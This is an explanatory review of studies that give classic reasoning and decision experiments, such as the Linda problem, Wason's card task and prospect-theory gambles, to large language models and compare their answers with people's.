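# Classical psychology experiments on large language models: what the studies found and why they disagree

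## How is a psychology experiment given to a language model?

Since about 2022, researchers have given large language models the experiments that psychologists devised to study how people reason, judge and choose. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. In the simplest case, the researcher sends the model the instructions and question that human participants read, records the reply, and compares it with people's replies and with the correct answer, if there is one.

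Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) proposed a name and a research programme for this field in *Machine Psychology*. They study how a model's outputs relate to its inputs, without examining its internal workings. Computer scientists had long compared models on benchmarks, sets of questions with an answer key and a score to maximise. A psychology experiment is instead meant to show how a model handles a problem. The experimenter designs the items so that different ways of handling the problem lead to different answers, then infers from the pattern of answers which one the model used. Hagendorff and colleagues trust such experiments more than questionnaires, because a model's descriptions of its own personality or morals shift easily with the wording of the request.

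### What the model does with a question

A language model produces a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The same question can therefore get different replies on different runs. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.3 and "B" a probability of 0.7 when it must name an option, a researcher who asks 100 times will get B about 70 times.

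A setting called temperature changes these odds. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, B's share in the example rises from 70% to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should give the same reply. In an early study of this kind, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) set the temperature to zero and took one answer per question from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Other researchers run each question many times and treat every run as a participant. The variation they find depends partly on the temperature they chose, and variation among one system's replies need not resemble variation among a hundred different people.

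How a model replies also depends on its training, which has two main parts. In the first, a base model learns only to predict the next piece of text. If it receives a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. The second part, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows requests, a model that reads images, or a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

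Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the difference between base and post-trained models because its developers published every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. From it, the developers made an "Instruct" version, which gives short, direct answers, and a "Think" version, which produces a reasoning trace first. Both went through three further steps: imitation of example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If Instruct and Think respond differently to the same experiment, the cause must lie in post-training, since they share a base. The difference between base and post-trained models is less sharp than the terms suggest, though, because the developers deliberately included some instructions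 and reasoning traces in a late stage of base training. Even the base model had therefore already been trained on the kind of text an assistant writes.

Reasoning adds a source of variation. Two runs of a reasoning model can begin with different steps and reach different answers, even when the final answer is nearly certain once the reasoning has been written.

### A paradigm, worked through

In psychology, a paradigm is a standard experimental task with a known pattern of human results. Most paradigms compare a control condition with a manipulated condition that differs from it in one respect. In the line-judging task that Solomon Asch introduced in the 1950s, participants say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. In the control condition, they judge alone and almost never err. In the manipulated condition, they answer after several other people, secretly working for the experimenter,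 have all named the same wrong line, and many participants go along with the group at least some of the time. Without the control condition, researchers could not tell whether participants were conforming or misjudging the lines. Hagendorff and colleagues apply the same standard to models, counting a behaviour as evidence of an underlying property only if the design has ruled out other ways of producing it. A model's failure on one version of a task also does not prove that it lacks the ability, just as people who can do arithmetic sometimes get easy sums wrong.

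Experiments that measure movement or pupil width need a participant with a body, but those that consist of text are easy to give to a language model. The easiest are vignettes, short written scenarios that end in a question or choice. Two from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 work on risky choice serve as the example here.

In one problem, the participant has just received a gift of 1,000 and must choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure 500. In the other problem, the gift is 2,000, and the participant must choose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Here most people gamble. Adding the gift to each result gives the sums with which a participant ends up:

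| Problem | Sure option | Gamble (even chances) |
|---|---|---|
| Gift of 1,000, then a gain | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, or 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 |
| Gift of 2,000, then a loss | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 | 2,000 − 0 = 2,000, or 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 |

The problems in the two rows offer the same choice, between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 2,000 or 1,000, but describe it differently.

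Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, says that a person should attach a utility *u* to each final level of wealth, weight it by its probability, and pick the option with the higher total. Let *w* stand for what the person owned beforehand. Someone who strictly prefers the sure option in the gain problem has

*u*(*w* + 1,500) > ½*u*(*w* + 2,000) + ½*u*(*w* + 1,000).

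Strictly preferring the gamble in the loss problem gives the same expression with the inequality sign reversed, and no utility function satisfies both. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people measure gains and losses from their wealth after the gift, and that each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. A gain of 500 is then worth more than half as much as a gain of 1,000, which favours taking the sure money, and a loss of 500 hurts more than half as much as a loss of 1,000, which favours the gamble.

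A model given both problems can answer with any of four pairs, which fall into three classes. Taking the sure option twice, or gambling twice, is consistent and therefore normative, meaning that logic, probability theory or, as here, expected utility theory allows it. Taking the sure gain and then gambling on the loss is human-like, because it matches what most people chose. Gambling on the gain and then taking the sure loss is neither, because it is inconsistent in the opposite direction from people. One run is weak evidence, because every option averages 1,500, so a chooser who cares only about the average outcome could give any of the four pairs by chance. Getting the same pair on 100 runs is stronger evidence. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which sorts answers in a similar way, reports the human-like pair on all 100 runs from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini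 1.5 Pro, models of 2023 and 2024, and the sure option twice on all 100 from Llama 3 70B. However, that study put both problems into one prompt, whereas Kahneman and Tversky gave them to separate groups of people.

The three classes work only if the task allows an answer in each. Many vignettes offer just two options, the correct one and the one that most people wrongly pick, so even random guesses would look either rational or human. Binz and Schulz therefore added a third option to such vignettes that was wrong and that people would not plausibly choose. In other paradigms most people answer correctly, so a model's correct answer fits both the rational and the human-like class.

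Some questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame each of several people deserves for a bad outcome (an example mentioned in *COGGYM*; Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) or whether it is permissible to harm one person to save five. For these questions, a model's answers can only be compared with people's answers.

### Sampling answers and scoring human ones

The lottery example used the more obvious method, which is to collect the model's own answers. A vignette needs only one prompt, but a task with many trials needs a program to carry earlier trials forward, because the model keeps no record from one request to the next. Binz and Schulz wrote software that described each trial in words, recorded GPT-3's choice, and added the choice and its outcome to the prompt for the next trial.

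Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a general tool on this principle. It reduces the participant's side of a study to two operations, showing information and asking a question, while ordinary code handles the assignment to conditions, the rounds and the calculations. By default, the tool adds each exchange to the text that the model sees later. The experimenter can turn this off for a single question, which is impossible with a human participant. For example, the experimenter can ask how much a participant trusts a partner without that exchange appearing in the text for later rounds.

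If the developer gives access to the model's probabilities, a researcher can read the probability of each option instead of counting replies. Binz and Schulz did this when they gave GPT-3 several of Kahneman and Tversky's problem pairs.

The other way of running an experiment is to feed the model the transcript of a human session and measure, at each response, the probability the model assigns to what the person actually did. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of such transcripts with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. One transcript comes from a task in which a person sees letter strings and presses E if the string is an English word and R if it is not. The participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but incorrectly pressed R for "seaplane".

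The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed response. Lower is better. Suppose a participant pressed the wrong key for "seaplane". A model that gave the correct key a probability of 0.95 and the wrong key 0.05 scores −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, on that trial. A model that gave the wrong key 0.3 scores about 1.2. To score well over many trials, a model must give errors a probability close to the rate at which people make them.

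Sampling a model's answers and scoring the probabilities it gives to people's answers measure different things. Imagine a question that 60% of people get wrong. A model that gives the common mistake 99% of the time looks very human when a researcher samples its answers, but its average score is about 1.85, where lower is better, because it gave almost no probability to the answers of the other 40% of people. A model that gives the mistake a probability of 0.45 will answer correctly more often than not, yet it scores about 0.72. Scoring also suits base models, which may not answer a question when asked but can always assign a probability to the next piece of text. Scoring requires access to those probabilities. Binz, Akata and colleagues, who wanted to compare base models with their post-trained versions, used three openly available families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo.

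### What the experiments are for

Whether the human-like pair of lottery choices counts as a success depends on the purpose of the experiment. Liu and colleagues observe that for researchers who want to understand models in their own right, a match with people and a departure from them are both informative. These researchers hope to find a regularity that carries over to new versions of the task and predicts where the model will go wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues defend using psychological vocabulary for such regularities, arguing that a description of a network's parts often fails to explain its behaviour. They accept, however, that words such as "reasoning" and "intuition" refer to different mechanisms in people and machines.

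An auditor who examines a model before a firm uses it has a narrower aim, which is to check that the model gives the normative answer under every reasonable wording. Bini and colleagues note that banks already use such models in customer service and financial advice. A financial adviser who changes a recommendation because the client describes the same outcomes as losses is a bad adviser, even if people commonly respond that way.

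When a model stands in for human participants, the standard reverses, and success means making the same errors as people, at the same rates and with the same variety from person to person. Binz, Akata and colleagues have in mind simulated patients for psychiatrists to practise on, forecasts of how a population will respond to a policy, and simulated pupils for testing a curriculum. A simulated pupil that never makes a pupil's mistakes would be useless for that test. Liu and colleagues offer their tool for a less demanding use, checking and piloting a study before any human takes part, where a run only has to expose a fault in the procedure. For claims about people, they hold that researchers must show that the model's responses match people's rather than assume it.

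Cognitive scientists also use the comparison to test theories about how the human mind works. If a model that learned only from text shows the same shift between gains and losses as people do, then the shift does not require firsthand experience of losing money, provided that the model did not pick up the answer from published accounts of the experiment. Failures can also be informative. Binz and Schulz suggested that GPT-3 did worse than people on some tasks because it had learned passively from text, while people learn by acting and asking questions. A single matching answer is weak evidence, since many processes could produce it. The model also has to respond as people do when the experimenter changes the task.

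Studies disagree about how closely models resemble people. Hagendorff and colleagues interpreted the evidence available in 2024 as showing that human-like biases had largely disappeared from the latest models, but two years later Wu and colleagues found that larger and more recent models reproduce human judgements better. Binz, Akata and colleagues found that base models were still becoming more human-like, but that post-training made them less so, and that in the Qwen family this effect grew with each generation.

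## Do models make the reasoning errors that people make?

Many classic reasoning experiments use problems with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. As in the lottery example, a model can answer correctly, make the mistake people usually make, or go wrong in some other way. An accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake the same way, so it cannot show whether a model that does badly is making human-like errors.

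Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve well-known vignettes. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken, bright and politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or both a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely. Most people choose it anyway, because the description fits a feminist. GPT-3 also made this mistake, which is called the conjunction fallacy.

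The cab problem tests whether people take account of base rates, meaning how common something is before any specific evidence is considered. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones blue. Only 12 of the 29 cabs called blue would be blue, so the probability that the cab in the accident was blue is about 41%. Many people say 80%, but GPT-3 came close to the correct answer.

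Three more vignettes came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to all three.

Of the 12 vignettes, GPT-3 answered six correctly and made the usual human mistake on the other six. Those answers could have come from a human participant, but small changes to the wording produced different kinds of mistakes. When Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that the cab was black, in a city with only blue and green cabs, GPT-3 gave 20%. When they wrote that the bat cost $1.00 more "than the bat", which makes no sense, it still gave the ball's price as 10 cents. In a repeated gambling task, GPT-3 lost less through bad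 choices than people did. It failed a causal task, however, making the same predictions whether the prompt said that substance A produced substance B or that B produced A.

### Trick questions and larger models

Three reflection questions are too few for statistical analysis, and GPT-3's training text probably contained them. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) therefore wrote 200 new items for *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, which compared 455 people with ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. Fifty items copied the structure of the bat-and-ball question. Another fifty were modeled on the question of how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, though 100 is tempting. Fifty more described something that keeps doubling. If a colony of bats doubles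 every day and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full on day 59, not day 30.

The smallest models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered one of them with "a lot". Models up to GPT-3-babbage gave the tempting wrong answer in less than 5% of their replies. The larger GPT-3-curie gave it in 21%, and the GPT-3-davinci models, the largest of that generation, gave it in between 70% and 90%, more often than people did. Better comprehension had made the models more likely to make this error. The tendency largely disappeared with ChatGPT.

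| Respondent | Correct | Tempting error | Any other reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, written reasoning blocked | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Most of ChatGPT's answers also set out the working first, whereas GPT-3 had given short phrases. To find out whether the working explained the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues asked both ChatGPT models for the shortest possible answer and told them not to explain. The replies no longer included written reasoning, but ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4's score fell by only seven percentage points. In the reverse test, the researchers told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra. It gave more correct answers, but calculation errors also replaced many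 of its human-like errors.

Practice on similar problems is another possible cause. When the prompt contained 30 solved examples, GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 0% to 78% correct on bat-and-ball problems without writing out any steps. ChatGPT may have had comparable practice during training, but OpenAI disclosed too little about it for outsiders to check.

The remaining 50 items were semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption. Most people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Another question put the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona, in the wrong place and asked who designed it. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without correcting the location, the researchers asked it separately where the church was, and counted the first reply as a human-like error only if the second was correct. GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted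 the false assumption in 72% of the illusions and identified it in 18%. ChatGPT-3.5 identified it in 74% and ChatGPT-4 in 88%. These items require general knowledge but no arithmetic, so the improvement was not limited to mathematical skill.

### When logic conflicts with belief

People also reason differently depending on what a problem is about. Many people accept the following argument because its conclusion is obviously true: every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. Far fewer people accept it if "write essays" becomes "are professors", although the logic stays the same. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect.

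In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested people and five models (Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5) on new arguments of this kind, called syllogisms. People and all five models judged validity more accurately when the logic agreed with belief. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 relied mainly on whether the conclusion was believable. With a simpler inference, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models answered well and the content made no detectable difference, so the effect depended on the logic being hard enough to get wrong. Later experiments, reviewed in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), found the effect in a wider range of logical inferences.

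The other hard task in the study was Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to test the rule. The correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose correctly when Binz and Schulz listed the cards as A, K, 4 and 7. When they listed them as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K, which is neither the correct answer nor the usual mistake.

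People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. If drinkers must be at least 21, most see that they should check the person with a beer and the person aged 16. Lampinen and colleagues compared realistic rules with arbitrary ones and asked models and people to choose exactly two of four cards, so a guess had a one-in-six chance of being right. All five models did better on the realistic rules, although for two the difference fell just short of statistical significance. As a group, the people in the study did no better than guessing on either kind of rule. Only the 15% who took longest to answer beat chance, and only on the realistic rules.

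The large models and people both did better with realistic rules, but the models beat people on this task, and their mistakes looked different. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less often and more often picked a card to which the rule did not apply, like the K above. However, this difference in errors shrank in some cases when the researchers stopped correcting the models' scores for how probable each answer was in general.

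People may make the usual mistake because they look for cases that confirm the rule, or because they simply pick the cards that the rule names. Adding a "not" to the rule distinguishes these explanations. If a vowel must *not* have an even number behind it, someone who picks the named cards still takes A and 4, which is now the correct choice. Experiments on people favour the second explanation, known as matching bias.

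Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine newer open models. They wrote 80 rules about what someone must or must not do, such as a nurse who must wear gloves if blood is spilled, and 80 arbitrary ones. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b got every "must" rule right but only 70% of the arbitrary ones. Qwen 3 32B, also a reasoning model, got 99% and 60%. Fewer than 10% of people usually solve the arbitrary version, so both models did far better than people, but they still did better on social rules than on arbitrary ones.

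Llama 3.3 70B, which was not a reasoning model, made errors that looked like matching bias. On the "must" rules, it needlessly turned over the card that satisfied the second half of the rule 62.5% of the time when the card matched the rule's wording, and never when it did not. Qwen 3 32B's scores on social and arbitrary rules followed the human pattern, but its remaining errors did not. It made few mistakes of this kind, and on arbitrary rules it turned over the needless card more often when the card did *not* match the wording (32.5%) than when it did (17.5%).

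### Problems about probability

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, focused on mistakes that people do not typically make. They gave seven models twelve tasks, ten runs each. Ten of the tasks concerned probability, including the Linda problem and a medical-test problem that, like the cab problem, depends on a base rate. Every model made more of these mistakes than human-like ones. Human-like errors made up 4% of GPT-4's responses and other errors 15%. The figures were 12.5% and 22% for Claude 2, and 22% and 44% for GPT-3.5. In one run, Bard, then Google's chatbot, worked out in its explanation that two cards needed to be turned over, but named only one in its answer.

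This result and the finding that GPT-3 mostly made human-like errors came from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. A bat-and-ball question has one tempting wrong answer, and a model that skips the calculation will probably give it. A medical-test problem takes several steps, and a model can make different errors at each one. The algebra experiment in the table above shows the same pattern within a single model, since longer working reduced the tempting wrong answers and increased other errors.

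The models were also inconsistent from run to run. GPT-4 solved the Linda problem in six runs out of ten, and Claude 2 in two. Versions that psychologists had reworded to help people did not reliably help models. Claude 2 improved from three correct runs to ten on the reworded medical-test problem, but GPT-4 fell from nine to six on the reworded version of Wason's cards. With only ten runs per task, GPT-4's drop could easily be chance, but Claude 2's improvement probably isn't.

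In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) report that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. They tested eight models, each with and without written reasoning, on 50 textbook probability exercises and on 20 problems chosen or written to mislead intuition. The models averaged 96% accuracy on the exercises but 59% on the misleading problems, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84%.

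One of the misleading problems altered the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, three doors hide one car and two goats, and a contestant picks a door, hoping for the car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, though most people think it makes no difference. In the altered version, the animals are sheep, and the contestant secretly wants one particular sheep instead of the car. The host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, reveals the one the contestant doesn't want.

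The contestant is equally likely to have first picked the car, the special sheep or the ordinary sheep. If the contestant picked the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host had an even chance of doing so. If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. The first door therefore hides the special sheep with probability 1/(1 + ½), or 2/3, and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is correct for the standard Monty Hall problem but wrong here, and is not the usual human intuition.

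Altering a problem can also bring the human error back. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on the conjunction problem. Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It was right in all 500 trials of the original and wrong in all 500 trials of an edited version. Reversing the order of the options never changed its choice, so it was not simply picking whichever came first.

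People do well on some probability problems. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers then applied Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to each participant's figures. People's second estimates came close to the result, as did those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from 2024 and early 2025.

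The models were more rigid, though. In at least 99% of sessions, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If that is true, whoever operated must have been the doctor. Claude gave the matching answer of 100% in all 210 sessions that asked about nurses first. When the nurse question came last, its median answer was 95%.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Even when nobody knows the true probability of an event, a set of estimates can contradict itself. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used this to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, with each question in a separate prompt. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

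P(*A*) + P(*B* and not *A*) − P(*A* or *B*) = 0.

In experiments on people, sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms average close to zero. Sums with one extra plus term come out too high, and those with two extra are too high by about twice as much. All four models showed the same pattern, and the larger model in each family deviated less.

One theory of the human pattern, the Bayesian Sampler, holds that people estimate a probability from a few imagined cases and then pull the result towards 50%. If θ is the probability that a person implicitly holds, *N* the number of imagined cases and β the strength of the pull, the average estimate is

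(*N*θ + β)/(*N* + 2β).

With *N* = 10 and β = 1, probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the sum above become estimates of 0.333, 0.25 and 0.5, so the sum is 0.083 instead of zero. Each extra plus term adds another 0.083, which is the pattern that people and models show.

A match of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Zhu and Griffiths note, answering 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern. They therefore also asked the models each question several times. The models' answers varied most near 0.5 and least near 0 and 1, as people's do.

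*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven recent models gave probability estimates that were consistent with one another. Each model read records, such as the past reports of a news source, and estimated the probability of a claim. In separate prompts, it estimated the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was careless. The direct estimate should equal the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely each kind of source is. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate differed from this weighted average by a mean of less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50%.

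The remaining contradictions went in different directions, whereas the models of 2023 had all deviated in the human direction. For claims with several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to rate the whole too high relative to the parts, as people do in the Linda problem, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to rate it too low. Potash used a different rule of probability from Zhu and Griffiths, so comparing their figures does not directly measure progress.

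### The same problems in three languages

In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) compared 169 people with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, Hebrew and Russian. In their version of Wason's task, an airline agent enforces the rule that passengers leaving the United States must show a passport. The correct answer is to check the passenger flying to London and the one holding only an identity card. In English, 19% of people solved the task, while every model solved it more than 80% of the time. Results in Hebrew were similar. In Russian, Claude and Gemini always solved it, but GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time, about the same as people.

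Two further questions tested the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. One asked whether R appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. Words that start with R are easier to think of, but R is more often the third letter in all three languages. Only 24% of people got this right in English, against 59% for GPT-4o, 72% for Claude and 95% for Gemini.

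The other question was whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, with "equally common" as a third option. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Language | More common word | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | no | 28% | 3% | 19% | 34% |
| Hebrew | no | 67% | 84% | 100% | 98% |
| Russian | yes | 19% | 92% | 100% | 30% |

Grander and colleagues interpret the low scores of Claude and Gemini in English, and of Gemini in Russian, as a human-like availability effect, because those scores did not differ significantly from people's. But similar accuracy does not show that models and people made the same mistake, since a wrong answer could be either the rarer word or "equally common". A tendency to answer "yes" would be a simpler explanation for part of the table, since it would lead to low scores in English and high scores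 in Russian, as GPT-4o and Claude had. But it would also lead to low scores in Hebrew, where both models did well, so neither a general preference for "yes" nor a general availability effect explains the results in all three languages.

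## Do models estimate and choose as people do?

Logic or probability theory could settle most of the reasoning problems so far. Choices between gambles often have no correct answer, since people may reasonably differ in how much risk they accept, and someone who estimates an unknown quantity can't be expected to get it exactly right. Psychologists who study such judgments therefore look for answers that change with something irrelevant, such as a random number or how the question is worded.

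### The human findings

Anchoring is the effect that seeing a number has on a later estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Gain-loss framing, which the lottery pair illustrated, is the effect on people's choices of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, 72% of people preferred a programme that was certain to save 200 of 600 patients to a gamble with the same average result. Among people told instead that 400 would die, only 22% preferred the sure programme.

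Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Most people refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to persist with something because of money already spent. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Just over half chose the $100 trip.

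Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, replaces the utility of final wealth with a value *v* for each gain or loss *x*. It also replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight π(*p*). In 1992, they fitted these formulas to their participants' choices:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses;

π(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*), with *c* = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

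The exponent 0.88 makes each additional unit gained or lost matter less, which explained the lottery pair, and the factor 2.25 represents loss aversion. The weighting formula inflates small probabilities, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 gets a weight of about 0.0144 instead of 0.001. Since 5,000 has a value of about 1,799, the gamble is worth 0.0144 × 1,799, or about 26, while a certain 5 is worth 4.1. Most people do prefer the gamble. If the same sums are losses, the theory predicts that people will accept a certain loss of 5 to avoid the small risk of losing 5,000, and most do.

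### Sixteen questions for twelve models

Bini and colleagues separated questions about preferences (what someone wants) from questions about beliefs (what someone thinks is true). The normative answers come from expected utility theory for preferences and from probability theory for beliefs.

Three of their six preference questions, on the lottery pair, loss aversion and the weighting of small probabilities, tested parts of prospect theory. The fourth tested narrow framing, the habit of judging each gain or saving separately instead of as part of a total. The fifth tested ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known odds. The last tested hyperbolic discounting. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, although the wait for the extra $10 is one day in both cases.

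Three of the ten belief questions tested whether the model took account of sample size. The rest covered base rates, the Linda problem, Wason's card task, anchoring, the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails after a run of heads) and two kinds of overconfidence.

The researchers chose a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They asked each model every question 100 times. The models date from 2023 and 2024, except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is slightly older. The table shows the number of questions on which each of the four large recent models gave mostly human-like or mostly normative answers.

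| Model | Preference questions, mostly human-like (of 6) | Belief questions, mostly normative (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Stronger models tended to give more human-like answers about preferences but more normative answers about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four preference questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly normative answers to all ten belief questions, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Across the four families, newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give a human-like answer about preferences and 41 points more likely to give a normative answer about beliefs. Larger models differed from smaller ones in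 the same directions, though the 22-point increase in human-like answers about preferences was not statistically significant.

None of the four large models showed all three parts of prospect theory, though only six questions tested preferences. On loss aversion, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer in 88% of runs and Claude 3 Opus in 66%, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never did. On the weighting of small probabilities, none of the four ever gave the human-like answer. GPT-4 gave the normative answer in 92% of runs, while Claude and Gemini always gave an answer that was neither normative nor human-like.

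### Forecasts and stock charts

Bini and colleagues also adapted two longer tasks from economics for the six models that could read images. In the first, a model saw a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next two. It then saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds in all. Each value equalled the previous one multiplied by a number ρ between 0 and 1, plus random noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50 above the average, the best forecast for the next value is 10 above the average. Someone who acts as though ρ were 0.6 will forecast 30 above the average.

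People make this mistake, expecting recent highs and lows to last longer than they do. The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) made it too. The larger ones came close to the correct forecast for the next value, but overestimated ρ, as people do, when asked to forecast five steps ahead. Telling the large models the exact form of the rule made even their next-step forecasts worse, while the same information makes no difference to people.

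In the second task, each model looked at price charts for 1,000 real stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show good returns. A stock's "visual salience" score is the average of its daily returns, with more weight given to the days that an algorithm estimates are eye-catching. Bini and colleagues report that larger models' investments depended more on this score, which they count as another case of preferences becoming more human-like.

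The published coefficients support a weaker conclusion. All three smaller models tended to invest less when the score was high, the opposite of what people do, although the relationship was close to zero for Claude 3 Haiku. Adding the estimated effect of size gives a coefficient of 0.017 for Claude 3 Opus, which has the same sign as in people, but −0.002 for GPT-4 and −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The larger GPT and Gemini models were therefore closer to the human pattern than the smaller ones but did not show it. The same regressions included the value that prospect theory gives to each stock's past returns. The smaller models invested more when that value was high, but this relationship was weaker in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, contrary to the trend in the six preference questions.

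### Asking for rational choices

Telling the models to answer as a rational investor who uses expected utility theory raised the share of normative answers by about 4 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3 points on questions about beliefs. Telling them to answer as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 4 points on questions about preferences. These changes are small, given that many of the models got the questions wrong more than half the time.

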